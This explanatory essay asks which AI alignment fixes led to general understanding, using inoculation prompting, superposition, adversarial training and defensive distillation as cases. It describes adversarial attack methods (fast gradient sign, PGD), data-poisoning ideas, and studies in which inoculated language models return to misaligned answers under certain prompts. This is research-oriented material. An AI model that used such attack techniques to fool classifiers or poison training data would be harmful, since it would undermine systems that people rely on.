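# Which AI alignment fixes led to general understanding

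## What counts as a fix and what counts as understanding

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as their developers and users intend. Much of this work consists of fixes, which are techniques introduced to remove one identified failure of an AI system. For example, someone finds that a slightly altered photograph fools an image classifier, or that a chatbot answers a dangerous request, and researchers devise a technique to stop it. Some fixes have also led to general understanding, meaning an account that explains why the fix works or fails, predicts new results, and holds beyond the original problem. Many have not, and how well a fix works is a poor guide to whether it led to understanding.

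*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. A leading machine-learning conference had just accepted all nine. Seven of them disrupted the signal that attackers use to search for harmful changes but did not eliminate the harmful changes themselves. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Those six defenses offer no real protection, but their failure gave researchers warning signs to look for in future defenses. For instance, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a guided search misses, the guided search is probably broken and the defense has not been properly tested.

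Inoculation prompting is nearly the reverse case. Developers can use it when training data contain bad behavior that they cannot easily filter out, such as programs that cheat on their tests. As Anthropic describes the technique, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that openly asks for the cheating, then remove it after training. This can work. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained language models on harmful advice under such an instruction, and one model then gave misaligned answers only 1.2% of the time without a special prompt. Researchers have not settled why it works. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offered what they called "initial insight". Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, sketched a mathematical model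 and acknowledged that its predictions are not accurate in all cases.

### What a network is and how training changes it

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers. Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data, and a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic learning rule as

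θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for a small step size. Take a toy network with one parameter and the loss (θ − 3)². At θ = 1 the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. With a step size of 0.1, one update moves θ to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. Real training does this to billions of parameters at once, over and over. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data or tasks.

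An attacker can use the same arithmetic by keeping the parameters fixed, taking the gradient with respect to an image's pixels, and changing the pixels to increase the loss. The 2018 defenses made that gradient unreliable.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and the word policy refers to the model seen as a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning, developers score outputs with a number, the reward, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Since the score is only a stand-in for what they want, they often keep track of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler:

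D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is the new policy, Q is the old one, and the sum runs over all possible outputs x. Suppose a model can answer a question only with yes or no. At first it gives each answer half the time. After fine-tuning, it answers yes 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. If the policy hadn't changed, the divergence would be 0. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so unlike an ordinary distance, the KL divergence depends on the order. It is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an output that had zero probability under the old one.

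### Concepts as directions, and what happens when they overlap

For each input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers called its activation. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and similarly a list of several thousand is an arrow in a space with several thousand dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode many high-level concepts as directions in such a space. The further the activation extends along the direction for "French", for example, the more strongly that concept is present. The dot product of the activation with an arrow of length 1 in the concept's direction measures this strength.

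Superposition is a network's storage of more concepts than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap and interfere. In two dimensions, two concepts can be stored as arrows at right angles, and changing one doesn't affect the reading of the other, but a third arrow can't be at right angles to both. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They found that the best arrangement in two dimensions for three equally important concepts that each appear rarely is an equilateral triangle, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. If each arrow has length 1, the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5, so pushing the activation by 0.2 along one concept's arrow changes the reading for each of the other two by 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.1. A fix that alters one concept can therefore change others unintentionally.

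A network can often tolerate this overlap. The toy networks end in a filter that sets negative readings to zero. When a single concept is present at full strength, the other two read −0.5, and the filter removes the error. When two concepts are present together, each reads 1 − 0.5, half its true strength, and the filter can't correct that. Rare concepts seldom occur together, though, so the extra storage is usually worth the occasional mistake. In an experiment with five concepts and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when concepts were common. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which treats the same toy network with equally important concepts, states that directions can stay at right angles until the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, after which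 they must overlap.

Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in large models. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear what would carry over to them. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence from image models, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both results concern single neurons, so directions that involve many neurons could still overlap. Where they do, the arithmetic of the triangle applies.

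### Four tests of general understanding

People can build a fix without knowing why it works because neural networks are complex. Simon and colleagues point out that experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network. Even so, according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is often unclear whether to attribute a behavior to individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data, and many people call the field "alchemy" because it lacks good explanations. With so many possible causes, plausible stories are easy to produce. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that analyzed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms that both looked valid. Four tests help to tell an explanation from a plausible story.

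An adequate account explains a fix's failures as well as its successes. Inoculation prompting shows why this is hard. When Kwon and colleagues gave their inoculated models the training instruction again ("You are a malicious, evil assistant"), the rate of misaligned answers rose from 1.2% to 48.1%. More surprisingly, Tan and colleagues had found that the harmless-looking prompt "You write secure code" can also bring the behavior back. An explanation that covers only the drop to 1.2% doesn't explain this.

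The account should also predict a result that was not used to build it. Philosophers call such a result use-novel, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long dispute over how much it should count. The philosopher Patrick Maher supports giving it extra weight with a thought experiment. One person sees 99 coin flips, then states a theory that lists them all and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another person states the same theory before any coin is flipped and gets the first 99 right. Most people trust the theory more in the second case, because such a run of successes suggests a reliable method. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing itself added nothing, and that theories proposed in advance merely tend to have other good grounds behind them. Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the strict view that data used to build a theory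 never support it. If you draw many tickets from an urn and use them to estimate the share of black ones, the draws support your estimate very well, even though you built it from them.

Howson's example depends on already knowing how the urn works. Researchers who study a new fix rarely have an agreed model like that, and they can try one explanation after another until one fits. A prediction that could have failed guards against this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to the routine machine learning practice of testing a model on data held back from training. The predicted result can be one that already exists, as long as nobody tuned the explanation to match it.

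To count as general understanding, a correct account of one fix in one model should also apply to other models or tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "reach" for an explanation's usefulness outside the problem that prompted it. Reach comes in degrees. Kwon and colleagues found that prompts bring back a suppressed behavior more strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one the training instruction produced. The pattern held for two quite different behaviors and two model sizes, but they tested only one model family, Qwen2.5. It is also a correlation, so it does not show that the internal state causes the behavior to return.

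The remaining test is whether the account has survived a serious challenge, meaning an attempt by informed people to show that it is wrong or that something simpler explains the same facts. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) challenges the natural assumption that inoculation works because the added instruction asks for the bad behavior. It reports that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also keep a learned trait from appearing where that prompt is absent, so at least part of the effect may have nothing to do with what the instruction says. Superposition is also being challenged, by Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that researchers first presented as an example of it. An idea that nobody has tried hard to break has neither passed nor failed this test.

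### Whether a fix worked and whether anyone learned from it

A fix can work even if the explanation for it is wrong. People easily confuse fixes with understanding because a fix usually comes with a reason it should work, and its success seems to confirm that reason. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a member of an inoculation prompting project wrote that the method did not seem to work in the way the team had first supposed. The team's original idea was that changing the instruction turns the bad behavior into obedience, so training does not teach the model to ignore instructions.

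The answers can combine in four ways. The steam engine is an example from outside AI. Simon and colleagues note that it came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it, and that the theory later explained much more than engines.

| | Researchers learned something general | Researchers learned little, or have not yet |
|---|---|---|
| The fix worked | The steam engine, which helped to prompt thermodynamics | Inoculation prompting, so long as its mechanism stays unsettled |
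| The fix failed | The 2018 defenses that hid their gradients | A banned-word filter that users evade by misspelling (an invented example) |

Both answers are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Whether inoculation prompting "worked" depends on whether one looks at the 1.2% or the 48.1%. Researchers can also learn from a fix years after it is adopted or abandoned, so its entry in the right-hand column is provisional. Some research aims both to fix a problem and to understand it, which the political scientist Donald Stokes called use-inspired research.

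### How a fix can lead to theory

Some fixes are also useful for experiments. Activation steering tries to change a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. An experimenter can also use it to change the activations along one direction and observe the effect, which gives better evidence that the direction matters than a correlation between the direction and the behavior.

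Other fixes come with a formula. For example, maximizing the reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence is a mathematical problem, so anyone can work out which policy solves it and how that policy relates to the starting policy. The formula may have implications that its inventors didn't consider when they introduced it to keep training stable.

Failed fixes can also lead to general understanding, especially when several fail for the same reason. The seven weak defenses of 2018 used quite different techniques. Some put the image through an operation that has no usable gradient, and others added randomness or a very long chain of computation. Their shared failure pointed to a flaw in how the field was testing defenses, whereas a single broken defense would have shown only that its own technique was bad.

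A case can look just like these routes even though the theory came first and the fix only applied it. For example, the idea that concepts correspond to directions should not be credited to activation steering for language models, which came later. As Elhage and colleagues recall, earlier work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, had found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". Steering experiments may still sharpen the idea or expose its limits.

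Some famous "fixes" had general aims from the start. Training a reward model on human comparisons began as a broad proposal for giving goals to learning systems, and developers only later applied it to particular faults in chatbots. If a technique like that leads to general knowledge, that is weak evidence about whether narrow repairs do. Each technique therefore has to be checked against the work that introduced it, to see which failure its inventors wanted to remove and how much of the theory they already had.

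## Adversarial training and the study of what image classifiers learn

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to cause its worst errors. Researchers use it to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, but it works only partly and makes most classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. However, it also gave researchers networks that resist small changes to an image, which they had lacked before. By comparing these with ordinary networks, they learned a good deal about what classifiers pick up from their data.

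### From spam filters to photographs

The problem is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004. A simple filter gives every word a weight and blocks an email if the weights of its words add up to too much. Spammers misspelled the words that raised the total and added innocent words that lowered it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues) treated this as a game between the filter's designer and an adversary who learns to defeat it. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a filter to get past it. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached images. Developers built filters that could read the images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise.

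Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in deep networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found a nearly invisible change for every image they tried. They altered one set of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labeled every one an ostrich. Random noise did far less damage. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half of the classifications were still right. Targeted changes about a sixteenth of that size made every classification wrong.

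The altered images also often fooled networks with a different design and networks trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits. Adversarial training began partly as a way to improve ordinary accuracy. When they added adversarial examples to the training data for a small digit classifier, its error on normal test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with a standard technique against overfitting.

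### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that pockets are unnecessary, because even a classifier as simple as a spam filter has the same weakness if its input is large enough. Consider CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε should raise it where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

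shift = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε = 8/255 (8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale), m = 0.01 and n = 3,072, the shift is about 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 = 0.96. No single change contributes more than a sliver of this. If the attacker chose the direction of each change by flipping a coin, the pushes would mostly cancel out. With every weight exactly 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be only about 0.017, which is why random noise is such a poor attack.

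A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that modern networks are close enough. They replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation. On handwritten digits, with a much larger ε of 0.25, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training on an equal mixture of normal and altered digits cut that to 17.9% and also reduced the error rate on normal digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. In a control experiment, training on digits with random noise of the same size only reduced the error rate on altered digits to 86.2%.

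The linear argument correctly predicted that an attack requiring little computation would work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument's central assumption directly by examining the path from a normal image to its altered version. If the assumption held literally, the network would behave as a linear function along that whole path. Instead, the path crossed more bends in the network's function than a path in a random direction did. The arithmetic still shows that many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but excessive linearity alone does not explain why real networks are vulnerable.

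### Training against the worst case

A network trained on one-step attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when they allowed large changes, networks trained this way had no resistance to an attack that takes several smaller steps. They therefore began by writing down what a successful defense would achieve:

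min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and δ the attacker's change. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each color value by up to 8 steps. The inner "max" finds the change that causes the greatest loss. E averages that loss over the data, and the outer "min" searches for parameters that minimize the average. If that minimum is close to zero, no change in S can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

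Training alternates between the two halves. For each image, the program picks a random starting point within the allowed range. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss. If a value leaves the allowed range, the program moves it back to the nearest edge. For example, a value that was originally 100 may vary from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 107, then to 109, which the program cuts back to 108, where it stays. The attack, called projected gradient descent (PGD), is complete after seven rounds. The program then holds the altered image fixed, gives it its correct label, and updates the network's parameters by the ordinary learning rule. The next time the same image comes up, the program runs a new attack against the updated network.

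Mądry and colleagues justified the outer update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for reducing the whole objective. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact solution to the inner problem. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. To check whether the inner search was missing much worse changes, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

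Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of normal images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. The same design scored 95.2% on normal images after ordinary training. Network size mattered a great deal. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) cites an evaluation in which adversarial training was the only approach that withstood carefully designed attacks, unlike the defenses that merely hid their gradients.

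The min-max objective defines robustness exactly, but it does not explain why ordinary training fails to produce it. Aleksander Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, who helped develop the objective, later studied that question using networks trained with it.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, they define:

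- a useful feature: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so the feature correlates with the correct label
- a robust feature: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so it still correlates with the label after the attacker's worst allowed change
- a useful, non-robust feature: one that is useful but fails the robust condition for every γ ≥ 0.

Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and another has 0.3, and an attacker can lower either correlation by 0.5. Under attack, the correlations fall to 0.3 and −0.2. The first feature is robust, while the second now points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them because both reduce the loss on normal images.

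A feature can separate classes well and still be fragile. If two classes of images differ by only 0.1 along a direction in which images otherwise hardly vary, that direction separates them very well, but an attacker needs to move an image by only 0.1 to put it in the other class. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed two normally distributed classes and proved that vulnerability in this case comes from the mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data. Adversarial training blends the two measures, which makes the classifier less sensitive to such directions.

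To test the idea on photographs, the researchers wanted a training set that contained only robust features. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete the fragile ones by hand, so they used an adversarially trained network, whose training had selected features that survive attack. The network computes these features in its last layer before the output. For each CIFAR-10 image, the researchers took a different, randomly chosen image, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same numbers in that layer, and gave it the original image's label. The features that the robust network used still matched the label, while anything left over from the random image was unrelated to it. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both normally and under attack. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the new classifier was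 accurate on normal images but had almost no robustness. Both classifiers were trained the same way, so the difference had to come from the data.

Their other construction needed only an ordinary network and an attack. They picked a wrong target class for each image, changed the image slightly until the network classified it as the target, and relabeled it to match. To a person, every resulting image looks mislabeled. They built a random-target set, where each target was drawn by chance, and a fixed-target set, where every image of a class got the same new label, so all birds might become "cats". They then trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 images with correct labels, where guessing would score 10%.

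| Training set | Accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% |

The fixed-target result is more surprising. Everything a person would recognize in those training images is paired with the wrong label, so birds, for example, are labeled as cats. A classifier that relied on those recognizable features would do worse than guessing. To score 43.7%, the classifier must have learned from the faint changes the attack added, and what it learned must also hold for normal images.

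This also explains why one attack fools many networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five network designs. As it predicted, designs that learned more from the fixed-target set were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that the account also implies a way to sabotage training. Someone who could invisibly alter every training image, while leaving the labels correct, could make the resulting classifier systematically confuse one class with another.

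### Objections and replies

Nakkiran mainly wanted to show that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns at all. He changed the attack so that each step pushed one network toward the wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the right one. The new attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but it fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard PGD. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment, the new classifier got 23.7% of normal test images right with standard PGD and 2.5% with his attack.

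He also gave an example in which the data have no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule separates them even if an attacker changes each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Yet when a network had memorized the wrong labels, an attacker could change its answer for almost every test image by changing each pixel by 0.01.

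Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted both results and said that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argued that the problem would remain even if the bugs were removed, because the fragile patterns would still be there. They also noted that Nakkiran's attack fitted their explanation of transfer, because it neither fooled other networks nor helped train them. That seems right, but the exchange did narrow the claim, since the standard attack finds useful patterns while a different attack on the same network finds errors peculiar to that network.

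Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the random-target result. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially unrelated to the label, but the attack shifts it slightly toward the new label, and a classifier can learn from that shift. Goh trained a simple classifier on provably robust features alone and got 23.5% from the random-target set, well above guessing. He got 6.81% from the fixed-target set, which is below guessing. In that set, a cat relabeled as a dog still has a value of at least 0.9, so a classifier that relies on this feature learns the wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the fixed-target set partly to rule out such leakage. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the random-target result of 63.3%.

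The definitions are weaker than the experiments. Nakkiran called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every dataset has features that satisfy it. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that adding a useless fragile signal to a useful robust one produces such a feature. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their framework allows this, but answered that a classifier relying on such mixtures would have failed the fixed-target experiment. They left a more precise definition to future work.

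It was also unclear what the fragile patterns looked like. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the data. They trained classifiers on mislabeled sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on images rebuilt with a robust network to keep only robust features. If the fragile patterns were unrelated to the robust ones, the classifiers should have done no better than guessing. After random-target training, they scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10. After the stricter fixed-target training, they scored only 11% to 14%, barely above guessing, though on a nine-class set of larger photographs they scored about 22% to 24%, against 11% for guessing. The results support a link between fragile and robust patterns but do not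 show how many fragile patterns are parts of recognizable things.

### Interference inside the network

Allen-Zhu and Li offered one explanation of how a network stores fragile patterns and why a particular change to the pixels fools it, which the presence of those patterns in the data does not explain. They studied two-layer networks trained on artificial data in which each input combines a few patterns from a long list, and proved that ordinary training leaves a faint mixture of many patterns in each neuron's weights. A normal input contains few of the patterns, so the mixture hardly responds to it, but an attacker can change the input specifically to activate the mixture. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves the neuron mostly unchanged. They found similar changes in real image networks, although the proof does not cover those.

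Superposition offers another mechanism, because the overlap between concepts lets an attacker change the reading of one by pushing others. If a hundred concepts each have a dot product of 0.1 with the direction for "dog", raising each of them by 0.02 adds 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the reading for "dog", though each concept contributes only 0.002. The linear argument adds up small contributions in the same way, but from pixels instead of overlapping concepts. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested the connection between superposition and adversarial examples in their work on toy networks.

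Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it in toy networks that represent 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. Making the concepts rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dropped sharply where concepts were stored in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. The arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

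*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) reports that one can calculate the best attack on a small artificial network in advance from the overlaps between its features, and that PGD finds nearly the same attack. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. Successful attacks on image classifiers also have the structure that this mechanism predicts. The paper presents the mechanism as a complement to explanations based on the data, and the two are compatible, since a network must represent the fragile patterns it learns from the data.

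The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct because nobody can measure their superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rebuild an activation from a small number of active features. These rebuilt the activations of more robust image classifiers more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Bereska and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but counted how many features a network effectively uses. They found that adversarial training can increase that number while making the network more robust, which contradicts the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. Training raised the number when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and lowered it when the task was hard or the network was small. Gorton and Lewis tested a fairly small network on ImageNet,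 a large and difficult collection of photographs, so both findings may be correct. But if robustness can come with more superposition, reducing superposition can't be the only way that adversarial training works. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof supports this conclusion, since the harmful mixtures appear even though the patterns in their data are at right angles.

Recent work on single neurons gives further reason to doubt the superposition account. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. By contrast, evidence from Cammarata and from Shone and Dunlap indicates that single neurons seldom mix unrelated concepts. This suggests that concepts overlap much less, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. Neither result rules the account out, because superposition is supposed to cause little interference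 on typical inputs, and an attacker searches for the exceptional input on which many small overlaps add up. Measuring how often neurons mix concepts on adversarial images would be a more direct test.

### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the shape of the region that a network assigns to a class. For the class "cat", this region contains every possible image that the network calls a cat with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. They then measured the number of dimensions that the samples fill:

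dimension = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one independent direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the formula gives 10. If one direction has nearly all the variance, it gives about 1.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the region of images that the network confidently assigns to a class fills about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. Real photographs of a class fill about 10, or about 20 by another measure based on distances between neighboring samples. Most of the images that the network confidently classifies as cats look like static to a person. Because the cat region extends in almost every direction, it passes close to almost every image, including photographs of dogs.

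If this explains adversarial examples, more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions, and random images should lie farther from those regions. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 networks, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions still had about 250 dimensions. For a few of the classes with the fewest dimensions, images sampled from the region began to look like real horses, dogs or deer.

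These are correlations, and the 90% confidence threshold may inflate them. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about normal images they classify correctly, so the threshold is stricter for them than for ordinary networks. The result also describes the region without explaining how training produces it, though fragile features or superposition could be part of the reason.

### Where adversarial training stands

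Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) compared 186 robust networks, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 93.6% of normal images and 75.28% of images under a standard set of strong attacks, which may change each color value by up to 8 steps. Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% under the same limit in 2017, against a weaker attack. The method has improved a great deal, but the best network still misclassifies about one image in four after changes that people hardly notice.

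Papers on robust networks rarely state how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel collected those figures. The table gives averages for each group, with gaps in percentage points.

| Images and limit on the attacker | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Gap to a matching ordinary network | Gap to the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −12.01 |
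| CIFAR-10, small total change | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 steps per value | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −17.88 |

Comparison with the matching network better measures how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary networks often use newer designs or more data. About half of the matches use a similar design because no figure was available for the same one. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from about 4 to 14 points.

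The work on fragile features explains why adversarial training should reduce accuracy on normal images. Some of the patterns it teaches a network to ignore are useful for classifying those images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that accuracy also falls because a network with less superposition has room for fewer concepts. Neither explanation makes the loss of accuracy unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues constructed an artificial case in which ordinary training gives an accurate but fragile classifier and adversarial training gives one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In the early experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training even improved accuracy slightly.

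All of these figures assume an attacker who keeps changes to an image within a small numerical limit. In a comment on Ilyas and colleagues' paper, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer called for a wider notion of robustness. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such limits cover only a very small part of the changes a classifier should withstand. For example, the visible noise that spammers used to cover images in the 2000s exceeds the limit.

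## Defenses that hid gradients

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to adversarial training, often to avoid its loss of accuracy and extra computation, but most failed once someone attacked them properly. Many failed because they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Their failure revealed little about what networks learn, but it changed how researchers test defenses.

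### How defensive distillation was meant to work

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into one small enough for a smartphone. The large network gives each training image a probability for every class, and the small network learns from these probabilities instead of the usual labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned this method into a defense by making both networks the same size. They reasoned that probabilities contain more information than labels. If the first network gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the second network learns that the two digits look alike. They expected this to make the second network less overconfident and less sensitive to small changes in the image.

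The method adjusts the last step of the classifier, the softmax, which turns a score z for each class into a probability:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all classes. T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. The developer trains the first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for the training images. The second network trains on those probabilities at the same temperature. The developer then sets T back to 1 before using the second network.

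Papernot and colleagues showed with calculus that if the scores stay fixed, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to every pixel. They expected the trained weights to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis. Their experiments seemed to support it. The success rate of an attack that makes large changes to a small number of pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on normal images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

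### Why the gradients vanished

The calculus was correct, but training changes the scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network whose scores are divided by 100 during training learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. They found that the total size of the scores for each image averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When T returns to 1, the scores stay large, so the network becomes almost completely certain of its answers.

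Suppose an ordinary network with two classes gives the right class a score of 5 and the wrong class a score of 0. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.0067. If the distilled network's scores are 500 and 0, that probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. But the border between the two classes lies where their scores are equal, and multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't move it, so any altered image that crossed the border before still crosses it.

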